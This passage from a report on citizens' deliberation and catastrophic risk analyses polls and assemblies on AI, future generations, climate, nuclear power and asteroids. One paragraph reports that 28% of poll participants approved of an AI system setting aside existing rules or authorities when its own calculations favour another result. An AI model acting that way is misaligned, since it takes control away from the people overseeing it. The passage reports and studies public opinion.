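OpenAI responded that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation, and pointed to existing work such as grants to ten teams for gathering public input. It promised to support research and partnerships in line with the recommendations but didn't commit to carrying out any particular one, and it didn't discuss the statements about takeover. The response fell well short of *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's plan for this and similar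 exercises, under which the results were to inform model evaluations and release criteria.

### The Global Dialogues

The Project has since built the Global Dialogues, a recurring international exercise. Each round asks roughly 1,000 people online about some aspect of AI. Participants answer some questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Nobody can read a thousand answers, so models on the Remesh platform predict how each participant would respond to every answer, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains.

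A 2024 pilot with 1,200 people in 68 countries produced the result closest to a trade-off about long-run risk. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024* review, more than 75% said they would give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. Unlike most polls on AI, this question included a sacrifice, but it was hypothetical. The danger was also concentrated power rather than extinction, although a world in which one government controls AI could be permanently awful.

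The 2025 rounds mostly dealt with daily life. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people and reports findings on trust, emotional support, children and work. It reports that 87.4% feared children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find. The summary has no findings on extinction or on AI escaping human control.

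Two other results from that year concern human control of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten participants in a round on AI agents preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes situations, such as moving money or suggesting medical treatment, even if that makes them slower. But in the project's *Democracy and AI*, 28% thought that an AI system should set aside existing rules or authorities when its own calculations point to a better result. More than a quarter of participants would apparently approve of behavior that people who worry about losing control of AI usually imagine happening against everyone's wishes.

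In the eighth round, held in 2026, 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions about jobs and the wealth that AI creates. Offered two futures in which AI does most tasks, 52% chose guaranteed jobs and 39% a guaranteed income, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The published findings again include nothing on catastrophe, which is unsurprising in a round about economics.

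In that round, a modest change in a forced-choice question produced nearly opposite results. When the organisers asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. When they asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better services. The Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. A ranking of "risks" and a ranking of "what governments should spend money on" might differ just as much on extinction.

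The public is interested in AI catastrophe, despite the lack of questions about it in the Dialogues. In June 2026, GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* described an international poll by the research company Public First in which loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described AI taking control.

### Choosing without deliberating

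In the AP-NORC survey, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers tied as priorities for government because respondents rated each one separately, but a pairwise vote, which asks people to choose between two options, can break that tie.

*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) argues, however, that pairwise comparisons may not be useful when options can carry equal weight or a decision is not zero-sum. For example, a company can test one model for both misinformation and power-seeking, so it may not need voters to choose between the tests. The objection is weaker for a regulator with 50 staff or a parliament with time for only one AI bill, which must set priorities.

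Pairwise scores would also suit a study of deliberation. Deliberation can raise ratings of every AI problem at once, but the average pairwise score stays at 50, so one statement's score can rise only if others fall. Organisers could run the same wiki survey before and after a deliberative poll, with a control group, to see whether the score for AI takeover had risen relative to the score for risks to jobs.

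The Project's exercises can't show this. The Global Dialogues come closer to deliberation than an ordinary poll, because participants see other people's reasons, and the Project says the format produces "considered judgments". But the published results don't compare the same people's answers before and after taking part. Participants also come from Prolific, an online panel company, and 67% of those in the 2026 round were under 35. In the 2023 exercise, almost everyone voted without discussing anything or hearing from an expert. The six who joined the roundtable had already voted and weren't asked to vote again.

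## Experiments on concern for future generations

Researchers in Finland have surveyed the same people before and after a discussion of the long term, which the organisers of the American ranking exercise did not do. The Finnish discussion was about regional planning, not AI. Concern for future people is linked to concern about catastrophe, though the two are different. Many arguments for giving priority to preventing extinction depend on the people who would never be born, so they can only persuade someone who cares about such people.

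### The Satakunta assembly

Satakunta is a region of about 224,000 people in south-west Finland. In 2020 its regional council was drafting a development plan up to 2050, and researchers from three Finnish universities worked with the regional authorities to hold a citizens' assembly on it. They invited a random sample of 6,000 residents, of whom 55 took part, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens’ Dialogue on the Future of Satakunta*. Another 226 had volunteered, but most dropped out when the pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the event and move it online. The organisers had originally planned for 120 participants, according to Setälä, Himmelroos and colleagues in *Deliberation, Imaginary Futures and Consideration of Future People’s Perspectives*. That number would have made the margins of error about a third narrower.

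Despite its name, the assembly worked more like a small deliberative poll. Participants commented on the council's visions of the future, but each chose their own top goals for the region. They answered the same survey questions a week beforehand, before receiving any briefing materials, and again during the break and at the end.

*Hopes over fears* (Leino and Kulha, 2023) describes the four-hour event, held on Zoom. The researchers divided the participants into ten small groups and randomly assigned half of them to a future design exercise. The 28 people in those groups first listened to a recording that told them to imagine travelling to 2050 without ageing. They pictured their home surroundings, conversations with people close to them and stories in the news. Then they wrote down their thoughts and considered what the people of 2050 would want the people of 2020 to do. The other 27 participants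 started discussing straight away.

The clearest change was in answers to a question about whose perspective should come first in planning the region's future. On a scale from 0 (the people who live there now) to 10 (the people who will live there later), the average rose from 5.74 to 6.55, a statistically significant increase at the 1% level.

The time-travel exercise seems to have added very little. The average rose by 0.85 points in the future design groups and by 0.77 in the ordinary ones, a difference of 0.08. But the reported significance levels imply a margin of error of about one point on that difference, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect large enough to double the gain from deliberation or cancel it.

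People in the future design groups said more often afterwards that they tried to see the future from their descendants' point of view. The recording had just told them to do nearly the same thing, so their answers are weak evidence of a new habit. They also rated taking future generations' perspective as slightly harder than the other groups did (5.52 against 6.08, where 10 is very easy). This difference could be due to chance, or they may have learned how hard it is by trying.

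All ten groups deliberated, so the random assignment tests the effect of the exercise, not of deliberation itself. There is no group of people who stayed at home to compare with the overall rise of 0.81. News is less likely to explain the rise than in polls with weeks between surveys, because these surveys were only about a week apart. A bigger worry is that participants could guess what the organisers hoped to hear. They had volunteered for an event about 2050, and after four hours they may have felt that "future inhabitants" was the right answer. As in Switzerland, the organisers could have used the volunteers who didn't attend as a control group, though an imperfect one, since most of them had chosen to drop out.

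### Thirty floods and two generations

The researchers also asked about sacrifice, in general terms and then in a specific case. Destructive floods are a recurring hazard in Satakunta, especially along its largest river, the Kokemäenjoki. Participants chose between three ways of protecting the region:

| Option | Floods prevented in this generation | Floods prevented in the next generation | Score |
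|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 1 |

Each option prevents 30 floods, so the options differ only in who benefits. The researchers left out an equal split because earlier work had found that most people choose one when they can and so avoid the moral choice.

The average score before deliberation was 0.42, which means the average choice prevents 10 + 20 × 0.42 = 18.4 floods in the next generation and 11.6 in this one. The apparent generosity to the next generation mostly reflects the options on offer, since somebody who picked at random would average 0.5. A score of 0.42 also means that more people chose A than chose B, by about 16 percentage points.

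After deliberation the average was 0.40, a fall of 0.02. Among 54 people, that is a net change equal to two people each moving one step toward the present. The future design groups moved a net total of about one step toward the future, and the ordinary groups about three steps toward the present. None of these changes is statistically significant.

The next table compares the flood question with the others for all participants combined. The last column gives each change as a share of its scale so the changes can be compared.

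| Question | Scale | Before | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for future rather than current inhabitants | 0–10 | 5.74 | +0.81 | 8% |
| Today's voters should be ready to accept a lower standard of living for future generations | 0–1 | 0.46 | +0.04 | 4% |
| I would pay more tax for future generations | 0–1 | 0.29 | +0.02 | 2% |
| Prevent floods in the next generation rather than this one | 0–1 | 0.42 | −0.02 | −2% |

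Answers changed less when the questions asked for a more definite sacrifice. The rise on the two questions about sacrifice was small, and statistically significant only when the researchers combined them. Answers moved a little more on the question about voters, which asks for a sacrifice from everyone, than on the question about the respondent's own taxes. With so few participants, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it matches Setälä's theory, which predicts that willingness to sacrifice is the hardest thing to change. However, Setälä helped run the Satakunta experiment before publishing that theory, so the match is not independent confirmation.

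The most obvious reason that the planning attitude moved and the flood choice did not is personal sacrifice. Participants can say that planners should think mainly of future residents without giving anything up, but switching from A to C means accepting ten more destructive floods in their own lifetime. It is easy to hold that view about planning and still choose A.

The planning question may also have measured participants' views on the purpose of regional plans rather than their generosity. The assembly met to discuss a plan for 2050, and a participant who learned what such a plan is for could reasonably conclude that it should suit the people who will live under it. Someone can hold that view without being committed to giving up flood protection.

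Part of the difference could come from the scales. A mild change of opinion can move a participant from 6 to 7 on an eleven-point scale, but it may not be enough to change their answer to the flood question, which has only three options. A shift of 8% on the flood question would have required about nine people to move one step toward the future. If a third of the participants changed their choice by one step in either direction, the margin of error would be about 8% of the scale. The experiment could therefore barely have detected a shift as large as the one in the planning attitude. The flood choice probably did move less, but the evidence for that is weaker than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests.

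The flood question is also a demanding test of concern for the future. A person who values both generations equally has no reason to choose B, which leaves the present with nothing and prevents no more floods in total. Such a person might even prefer A, expecting the next generation to be richer and have better flood defences. Preventing a catastrophe usually protects people alive now as well, and the possible loss to later generations is far larger than the sacrifice needed to prevent it. A closer comparison would be a choice to accept five more floods now in order to prevent fifty later. Deliberation might well increase support for that trade even if it did not increase support for B in Satakunta. MacKenzie and Caluwaerts did find that deliberation made people more willing to pay for climate policy.

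#### The goals that participants chose

The assembly's main task came closer to measuring relative priority. Participants picked the three goals that mattered most to them from a list that included health services, inequality, jobs, education, transport, biodiversity, climate change mitigation and cultural heritage. After deliberation, they most often chose economic development and jobs, education, and a well-functioning transport system. The most notable change from the first survey was greater support for education.

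Participants who had become more inclined to plan for future inhabitants still put jobs and transport ahead of climate change and biodiversity. These priorities may be consistent, since the region is ageing and a participant might think the best thing to leave the people of 2050 is a place where they can find work. Education also benefits the young in particular. But the result does show that a person can become more concerned about the future without becoming more concerned about disasters in it. Members of an assembly on AI could likewise come to care more about their grandchildren and therefore recommend better schools. The list in Satakunta contained no catastrophe other than climate change, so we can't tell where members would have ranked a pandemic or an AI takeover.

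### Hope, fear and compassion

Leino and Kulha looked at emotions partly because people may avoid thinking about a future that frightens them. In both surveys, participants rated how strongly they felt each of seven emotions when they thought about Satakunta in 2050, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

| Emotion | Before | After | Change, future design groups | Change, ordinary groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
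| Hope | 3.45 | 3.85 | +0.37 | +0.42 |
| Compassion | 3.08 | 3.32 | +0.56 | −0.08 |
| Fear | 2.23 | 1.96 | −0.44 | −0.08 |
| Confusion | 2.23 | 2.02 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Worry | 3.00 | 2.81 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

Hope is the most convincing result, because it rose by a similar and statistically significant amount in both halves of the assembly. Fear fell overall, mostly in the future design groups, while the other two emotions, anxiety and sympathy, hardly changed. On an index that combined hope with the absence of worry, fear, confusion and anxiety, 31 of the 53 participants who answered ended higher and 9 ended lower.

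Compassion is the only emotion for which the two halves changed by significantly different amounts, and the time travel may not be the cause. With seven emotions compared, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck alone (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30, if the emotions were independent). The future design groups also started well below the others, at 2.81 against 3.35, and ended about level, at 3.37 against 3.27. Most of the apparent effect comes from this initial gap closing, which often happens when one group's first average is low by chance.

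A researcher interviewed 17 of the participants in November and December. Most had enjoyed the assembly, and several felt more able to influence things, though many doubted it would affect the regional plan. A few were still deeply pessimistic about the ageing population and the lack of jobs. One tried not to think about the future at all. The surveys stopped on the day of the event, and Leino and Kulha say they don't know whether the changes in emotion lasted.

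More hope and less fear could raise or lower the priority people give to catastrophic risk. Leino and Kulha think hope should help, because people think more often about a future they find pleasant to imagine, and are more willing to act when they believe action can work. They also warn that hope can turn into unwarranted optimism, which leads people to treat a danger as somebody else's problem. More hope is probably useful for a region that is losing young people. Its effect is less clear for extinction risk, because a member who leaves an assembly less frightened may become able to think about the danger or may stop worrying about it.

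Perspective-taking might matter less for AI. In *Benefits of citizen deliberation for future-regarding governance*, Ojanen argues that deliberation is more likely to bring perspective-taking and positive emotions when the topic is climate than when it is technology. For technology, Ojanen expects more from practical effects, such as slowing the release of unsafe products and keeping companies' short-term interests out of the decision. An assembly could have both effects without changing how its members feel about the future.

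### Speaking for the people of 2060

Future design comes from Japan. The exercise with costumes that Setälä discusses took place in 2015 in Yahaba, a town in Iwate Prefecture, where residents were helping to draft a long-term vision for the town. Keishiro Hara of Osaka University and colleagues sorted them into four groups of five or six, according to an account from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Two groups discussed the town as its present residents. The other two spoke throughout as future residents, "the people of 2060." This instruction was much stronger than the one in Satakunta, where participants only imagined the future and then tried to keep it in mind.

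The groups speaking for the future set very different goals, and Osaka University reports that they also used different criteria to reach their decisions. One group proposed turning Mount Nansho, the town's symbol, into a nature park named after Kenji Miyazawa, the author of *Night on the Galactic Railroad*, according to Kyoto University of Advanced Science's Future Design Research Center. The park is a modest example of long-term thinking, but it suggests that people who speak for a later generation consider what they would be glad to have inherited.

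Ritsuji Yoshioka later held another future design session with the same participants on the town's water supply. They proposed raising water rates, and the town did so. Because the participants then had to pay the higher rates, their proposal is a better measure of willingness to sacrifice than agreement with a statement about taxes. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" and set up an office to use the method in policy making.

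These accounts come from people who promote future design, and the Yahaba workshops were far too small to settle much. Participants in the same group influence one another, so the comparison of goals is effectively between two groups and two others. If the role had no effect and the organisers had assigned it at random, the two most far-sighted of the four groups would still have been the two future groups one time in six. The water session had no comparison group, and residents who learn that their pipes need replacing might vote for higher rates even without imagining that they live in the future.

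Playing a role also hides what participants themselves want, as does an assembly's mandate to represent the future. In Satakunta, private surveys of participants' personal views showed no clear effect from a milder exercise. The Yahaba experiment measured what groups proposed while in role. Together, the results suggest that future design does more to change what a group recommends than what its members privately want. Changing the recommendations may be enough for an organiser who wants an assembly to take catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the public thinks.

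Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tried to measure the effect under better control in a 2017 laboratory experiment, which The Living Library excerpts. They used a game in which players' choices affect those who come after them. In some groups, one or more players represented an imaginary future generation and negotiated with the others. When participants faced such a player, 60% chose the sustainable option and 40% did not. Without one, fewer chose it. The result suggests that a stand-in can partly answer the objection that future people cannot attend an assembly. However, a short game among strangers is very different from a national decision about AI, where the present generation could lose much more by holding back.

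Other experiments have used the method with government officials. Hara, Naya and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making*, studied four workshops held in 2019 in Suita, a city in Osaka Prefecture, where residents and city officials worked on an environmental plan while speaking for future generations. The researchers tracked how participants' perceptions changed over the sessions and examined whether personal characteristics affected their decisions. Hara, Ikenaga and Arai (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, used the method with municipal policymakers. These designs can show how officials reason in the role, but researchers would still need to assign people at random and survey them again after they left the role to find out whether it changes their own priorities.

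RIETI's *Policy Update 118*, a column in favour of future design, argues that laboratory experiments, field experiments and large surveys have already shown that the method restrains short-sightedness. The laboratory game supports this claim for decisions made while someone speaks for future generations. The Satakunta experiment, which used random assignment and dealt with real regional policy, makes the rest of the claim less certain.

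### The European panel on intergenerational fairness

A much larger group considered future generations in 2025, when the European Commission was preparing a strategy on fairness between generations. The Commission convened 150 people from all 27 member states for three weekends between September and November. The Sortition Foundation and its local partners recruited them by knocking on doors in 150 randomly selected places, according to *Treating all generations fairly* (2026). A third of the participants were under 29. The Commission asked them what the EU should do now to treat both people alive today and those who come after them fairly.

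They answered with 24 recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) counts seven that emphasise education, on subjects from civics to healthy diets. Others call for affordable housing, fair pensions, clean energy, support for sustainable farming, a harmonised tax system, better public health systems and stronger defence. One would create an EU committee to hold people accountable for environmental damage.

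*Reflections from the European Citizens' Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* (Winzer, 2025) quotes the panel's proposal for an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness, which would represent future generations in EU policymaking. Half of its members would be experts and half would be citizens chosen by lot. Winzer, who watched the final session for a foundation that campaigns for the rights of future generations, considered this the most significant of the panel's 24 recommendations. The council resembles the futures assemblies that John and MacAskill proposed, but here ordinary people asked for such a body themselves after being invited to think about fairness.

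The European Commission published its strategy in March 2026. Winzer (2026), in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, describes it as the first comprehensive European framework for sharing opportunities and burdens fairly between generations. The Commission responded to the recommendation on representation by reaffirming its Youth Check and promising young people more chances to contribute to policy, but its staff document doesn't mention an independent council. The Commission also plans an AI-based "Futures Balance Tool" to analyse how new policies affect the young. These measures all help people who are already alive, and the strategy isn't binding.

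The Commission didn't ask about AI, but two of the recommendations are about it. One aims to prevent AI from harming employment and living standards, and the other would set boundaries for its responsible use. The Commission's summary also includes the phrase "mitigating technological risks", which is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, but neither the published titles nor the summary mentions extinction or loss of control. Members came closest to addressing catastrophe when they asked for peace, food security and resilience in a crisis.

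The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, written by professionals, did address long-term existential risks, and its proposals included a European research institution for AI. People who already had existential risk in mind could therefore raise it under this topic. The panel's silence is stronger evidence than that of the residents of Snohomish County, who had to discuss their county's software, but weaker than it would be from a panel on AI.

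The way the Commission presented the topic probably kept members' attention on people alive today. According to its page *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*, it invited them to reflect on issues including how to bridge generational divides and how to balance the needs of all age groups. In everyday speech, "generations" means living age groups, such as grandparents and teenagers, and a member who hears the word will think of pensions and rents well before people living centuries from now. Members of the public who contributed to the Commission's online consultation seem to have read it the same way, since an action plan against age discrimination was among the most endorsed proposals.

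The recommendations also cannot show whether members became more concerned about the future, because the European Commission reports no survey of their views before and after. The Commission has since held a separate citizens' panel on preparedness, a subject much more closely related to catastrophe. Its *Documents* page dates that panel's final recommendations to 24 May 2026.

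## Deliberation on climate, nuclear power and asteroids

Some mini-publics have had severe harm on the agenda from the start, unlike the European panel, which could discuss fairness between generations for three weekends without considering a disaster. Some of them met long before ChatGPT existed. The hazards they considered range from climate change, which is already happening, to an asteroid large enough to threaten everyone, which almost certainly won't hit Earth in any participant's lifetime.

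### Climate worry and the gas tax

For Stanford's 2021 America in One Room poll on climate and energy, NORC recruited a representative sample of 962 Americans, who met online in 104 small groups, and a separate control group of 661, who only answered the surveys.

Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more, but most Republicans stayed wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas. Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear plants.

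The figure of 66 comes from comparing participants only with their own earlier answers. For a stricter test, the researchers took the 27 most divisive questions, those on which at least 15% of each party had started at opposite ends of the scale. On 22 of them, participants' answers changed significantly relative to the control group's. The control group's answers hardly changed, apart from a slight drift toward the middle among people who had started at the extremes.

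Participants also agreed more with four factual statements about climate change, especially those who had initially opposed climate policy. Worry rose too, and more evenly across the political spectrum. Participants who became more worried also tended to move toward supporting climate action, but the same survey measured both, so either change could have caused the other.

This result fits the first half of the theoretical prediction, that deliberation raises absolute concern. It can't test the second half, because the event was entirely about climate and participants didn't have to rank it against wages or hospitals. Even the rise in worry is ambiguous, because the three questions used to measure it were about the current state of the natural environment. A participant might have become more worried about present damage without becoming more worried about a catastrophe in 2090.

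*Paying for the future* (MacKenzie and Caluwaerts, 2021) reports a smaller experiment in which 330 people considered two American policies, a higher federal gas tax and a tree-planting programme. Only some of them discussed the policies with each other. Those who did became more supportive of government action on the gas tax and more willing to pay higher gas taxes themselves.

That is a better result for deliberation than in Satakunta, where answers about paying more tax barely changed. The Finnish sample was small, and a gas tax may be easier to accept than a tax "for future generations", since drivers know what it is for and can avoid some of it by driving less. Participants didn't actually have to pay anything, but a gas tax is a much more definite sacrifice than slower AI development.

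### Assemblies that go further than governments

There have been 20 national and more than 170 local climate assemblies, mostly in Europe, according to Pfeffer's *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026). Pfeffer concludes that climate assemblies consistently proposed more ambitious policies than governments did.

In 2022, 100 people who lived or worked in Luxembourg met over five weekends as a climate assembly. Luxembourg has the highest emissions per person in Europe. The assembly made 56 recommendations, most of them for stricter policies, including fewer livestock and higher carbon taxes on individuals and industry. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, cite earlier research that found assemblies elsewhere also favored stricter policies than representative institutions did.

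The comparison is between members and politicians, not between members before and after deliberation, so it doesn't show that deliberation made the members stricter. Politicians have to worry about the next election, the farm lobby and their coalition partners. Paulis and colleagues also note research showing that people tend to underestimate how much support green policies have. An assembly could therefore go well beyond its government without any member changing their mind. The American poll is much better evidence that participants change their minds.

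Strict recommendations seldom change policy. Pfeffer found that assemblies sometimes shifted the balance of power or sped up a decision, but in most cases did neither. They helped mainly where political leaders had delegated some authority to them and actively supported them. An assembly's endorsement can make an unpopular policy more acceptable to the public, though no more than an endorsement from another trusted source would.

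Luxembourg's climate assembly had political support, since the prime minister had promised to use its results. Even so, only five of its 56 recommendations led to entirely new measures in the national climate plan, although many others reinforced existing policy. The government raised the carbon tax on individuals from €20 to €30 a tonne but declined to reduce livestock. Paulis and colleagues surveyed 1,777 residents afterwards and found that people accepted a proposal mostly because they agreed with it. Among those who disagreed, people who thought assemblies were fair were more willing to let the government go ahead.

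### Nuclear power in Finland and South Korea

Climate forums are mostly about how fast to reduce a danger that experts agree on. Nuclear power is a harder topic because experts disagree about how much weight to give the danger, and because doing without a reactor also has drawbacks.

In November 2006, 135 people from the Turku region of Finland considered whether the country should build a sixth nuclear plant (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne 2008, *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*). They read a briefing and questioned four experts. Two experts were in favour, including a director of a nuclear power company, and two were against, including a Green member of parliament. The participants then talked for three hours in 12 groups. Half the groups decided by secret ballot, and the other half had to write a common statement.

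The researchers surveyed participants after the expert panel and again after the discussion, so their design can separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion, but their paper concentrates on side effects. Participants learned about energy, trusted parliament and politicians more, and became more willing to save electricity. They also felt slightly less competent in politics. Saving electricity is a small sacrifice, but none of these findings shows whether participants came to give accidents more weight.

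South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to phase out nuclear power and halted work on two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, when they were almost 30% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion. After protests, his government agreed to let a deliberative poll, held in 2017, decide whether to finish them.

People were certainly thinking about accidents. Fukushima had happened only six years earlier, and an earthquake had since struck Gyeongju, not far from the site. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reports an environmental group's view that the reactors could withstand a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, but that the country could have one as large as 7.5. That larger earthquake would release about eight times as much energy. Government scientists had also found four active faults within 40 kilometres.

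According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the organisers drew 500 people from 5,981 volunteers, balancing them by age, sex and initial opinion. Over a month, participants received 11 online lectures and a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter. In October, 471 of them met for three days to hear the two sides present and rebut each other, and to talk in groups of nine or ten.

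In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to cancel them. Yet 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to maintain it. Participants rated safety most important, at 6.7 out of 7, ahead of a stable energy supply at 6.33 and the environment at 6.29.

#### Whether learning changed the weight of accidents

Learning seems to have had little effect on how much weight South Koreans gave to accidents. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) compared surveys from the start and end of the three-day meeting. Ratings of safety hardly changed. The only consideration whose rating changed significantly was the effect on regional and national industry, which probably became more important to people who had been undecided. About 130 participants arrived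 undecided and only about 13 still were at the end, as opinion moved toward finishing the reactors.

An average of 6.7 out of 7 could hardly rise. Participants had also spent weeks with the sourcebook and lectures before the first of the two surveys. If reading about fault lines had changed how important they considered safety, most of the change would have happened before then.

People who gave safety less weight were more likely to vote for the reactors. But safety remained the top consideration for the group as a whole, and the group still voted to build. Many participants must have thought the reactors safe enough, or thought that two more would add little to the risk from those already running. The committee that ran the poll said participants had often given stability of supply as a reason, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

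Participants also gave a lot of attention to the people living near the plants. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, analysed participants' written suggestions for what the government should do next. Local concerns came third, after nuclear policy and renewable energy, though the materials had hardly covered them. Kim and Yim attribute this to a presentation just before the final survey, in which a campaigner described the ruined lives of people near existing plants.

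That explanation fits only part of the data. Of the 90 mentions of compensating residents, 71 were about what to do if the government cancelled the reactors and 19 were about what to do if it finished them. Fear of radiation should have produced the opposite pattern. Many participants may have thought that towns promised jobs and money deserved something if the project ended. Either way, participants often mentioned identifiable people with a present-day grievance, although the agenda did little to prompt this.

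Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Moon accepted the result within two days and promised to make reactors safer. Moon also ruled out new reactors. The deliberation had far more influence than most climate assemblies have had, which fits Pfeffer's finding about leaders who delegate authority in advance.

Participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to talk, especially as they spent much of it choosing questions for the experts. National television was showing debates on the reactors at the time, which may have caused some of the change in opinion.

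South Korea used a similar process in 2020 to decide whether the Wolseong plant should expand its storage for spent fuel. According to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*, 118 of 145 participants supported the expansion. Without more storage, the plant would have had to shut down within about two years, so the consequence of refusing was immediate and obvious.

### Asteroids

In November 2014, NASA asked ordinary Americans about asteroid impacts, which could in principle kill everyone. NASA and ECAST, a network of universities and science museums, held two one-day forums, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. Participants watched a planetarium show, put questions to NASA experts and talked at tables of six to eight. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports the results in detail.

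The first question was how to find dangerous asteroids. Participants could keep the existing telescopes, which cost $10–20 million a year, build more on the ground for about $50 million a year over several decades, or launch one or two space telescopes at roughly $500 million each. The space telescopes received 88.2% of first choices, and keeping only the existing telescopes received 3.8%.

Groups said a space telescope was feasible and would give the most complete coverage. Many saw asteroids as a global problem and wanted other countries to share the work and the cost. One group described the spending as an investment, not a cost. Of 27 group plans, 18 mentioned cost, but only three questioned whether there would be enough money or where it would come from.

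Participants may have chosen a less expensive option than they realised. The organisers' cards called the space telescope the most expensive option, but $50 million a year for 30 years is $1.5 billion, enough to buy three telescopes before running costs. One telescope would cost less than $2 per American. The vote shows that people will readily fund low-cost protection against a catastrophe, but not what they would give up for it, since nobody asked them to choose between a telescope and, say, a hospital. The 88.2% result also can't be attributed to deliberation, because there was no vote beforehand and the briefing said that many experts favoured a space-based system.

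#### How participants handled probability

In the next session, participants considered how to respond to an approaching asteroid. The organisers varied its size, its chance of hitting Earth and the time left. Participants could choose more than one response. The table gives the percentage who chose to use a nuclear explosion, ram the asteroid with a spacecraft, or do nothing.

| Threat | Time left | Chance of impact | Nuclear explosion | Ramming | No action |
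|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 4 years | 75% | 57 | 67 | 4 |
| Regional | 4 years | 25% | 41 | 62 | 6 |
| Continental | 20 years | 50% | 73 | 60 | 2 |
| Continental | 20 years | 10% | 41 | 49 | 21 |
| Global | 20 years | 50% | 74 | 44 | 6 |
| Global | 20 years | 10% | 70 | 48 | 6 |
| Global | 50–100 years | 10% | 39 | 43 | 15 |

When the probability of a continental disaster was lowered from 50% to 10%, support for a nuclear explosion fell by 32 points, and at 10% a fifth of participants were content to do nothing. For a global disaster, the same change reduced support by only 4 points, or four people out of 94.

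This is a sensible way to respond, not a failure to understand probability. A 10% chance of killing seven billion people means 700 million expected deaths, which already justifies the strongest response available, so a 50% chance can't justify a stronger one. The order in which the groups considered the probabilities may also have mattered. The continental group started at 50% and went down, while the global group started at 10% and went up, and people who have just endorsed a drastic measure have little reason to withdraw their support when the danger grows.

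Support for a nuclear explosion fell to 39% when a global impact was 50 to 100 years away. Some of this drop may reflect indifference to people not yet born, but many participants also expected better technology, which is a good reason to wait. Support for a slower method, in which a spacecraft's gravity gradually pulls the asteroid off course, rose from 26% to 40%.

Participants' written comments contain some confusion about probability, though perhaps less than the organisers thought. One participant wrote that, since no method was certain, combining three would improve the odds. Tomblin and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, but it is correct if the methods can fail independently. If three independent methods each have a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 94% (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94). Another participant thought that a lower chance of impact made the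 chosen strategy more certain, which looks like a mistake.

Participants worried about a failed launch, fragments and breaking the ban on nuclear weapons in space. A few refused to use nuclear weapons even to save the planet, while others thought any method should be allowed when everyone's survival was at stake. Considering nuclear weapons also seems to have made people want more international control. Support for an international consortium that included NASA rose from 57% in the first session to between 62% and 76% in the second, and support for a leading role for private industry fell.

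#### Knowledge without more concern

Surveys before and after the asteroid forums show that participants learned a lot. On a scale from 1 ("absolutely agree") to 7 ("absolutely disagree"), their average answer to a statement about knowing how often medium-sized asteroids hit Earth went from 3.62 to 2.03. But they agreed slightly less afterwards that dealing with asteroids would affect their children's quality of life (2.05 before, 2.23 after).

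One statement, that asteroids and space exploration were not the most important scientific subject to the respondent, came close to measuring relative priority. The average response moved slightly toward agreement, from 4.63 to 4.36. Neither change was statistically significant and there was no control group, so the safest reading is that a day of learning about asteroids barely changed how important respondents thought the subject was.

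Part of the explanation may be that the news was reassuring. Participants learned that astronomers had already found more than 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and that none was likely to threaten Earth for centuries. They had also volunteered to spend a Saturday discussing asteroids, so they presumably already cared about the subject. When the same people discussed going to Mars, some objected that there were more urgent problems on Earth.

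The 2014 forums took place well before NASA's DART mission, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes that mission as most people's first sign, outside the cinema, that NASA was serious about defending the planet. An asteroid strike therefore probably seemed about as close to science fiction to most participants as an AI takeover did.

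### What carries over to AI

The three hazards differ from AI in ways that affect how much their results can predict. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| | Climate change | Nuclear power | Asteroids | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement on the danger | High | Low | High | Low |
| Visible damage | Widespread | Rare but severe | Rare | Little so far |
| Cost of prevention | Large, partly known | Large, partly known | Small, known | Unknown |
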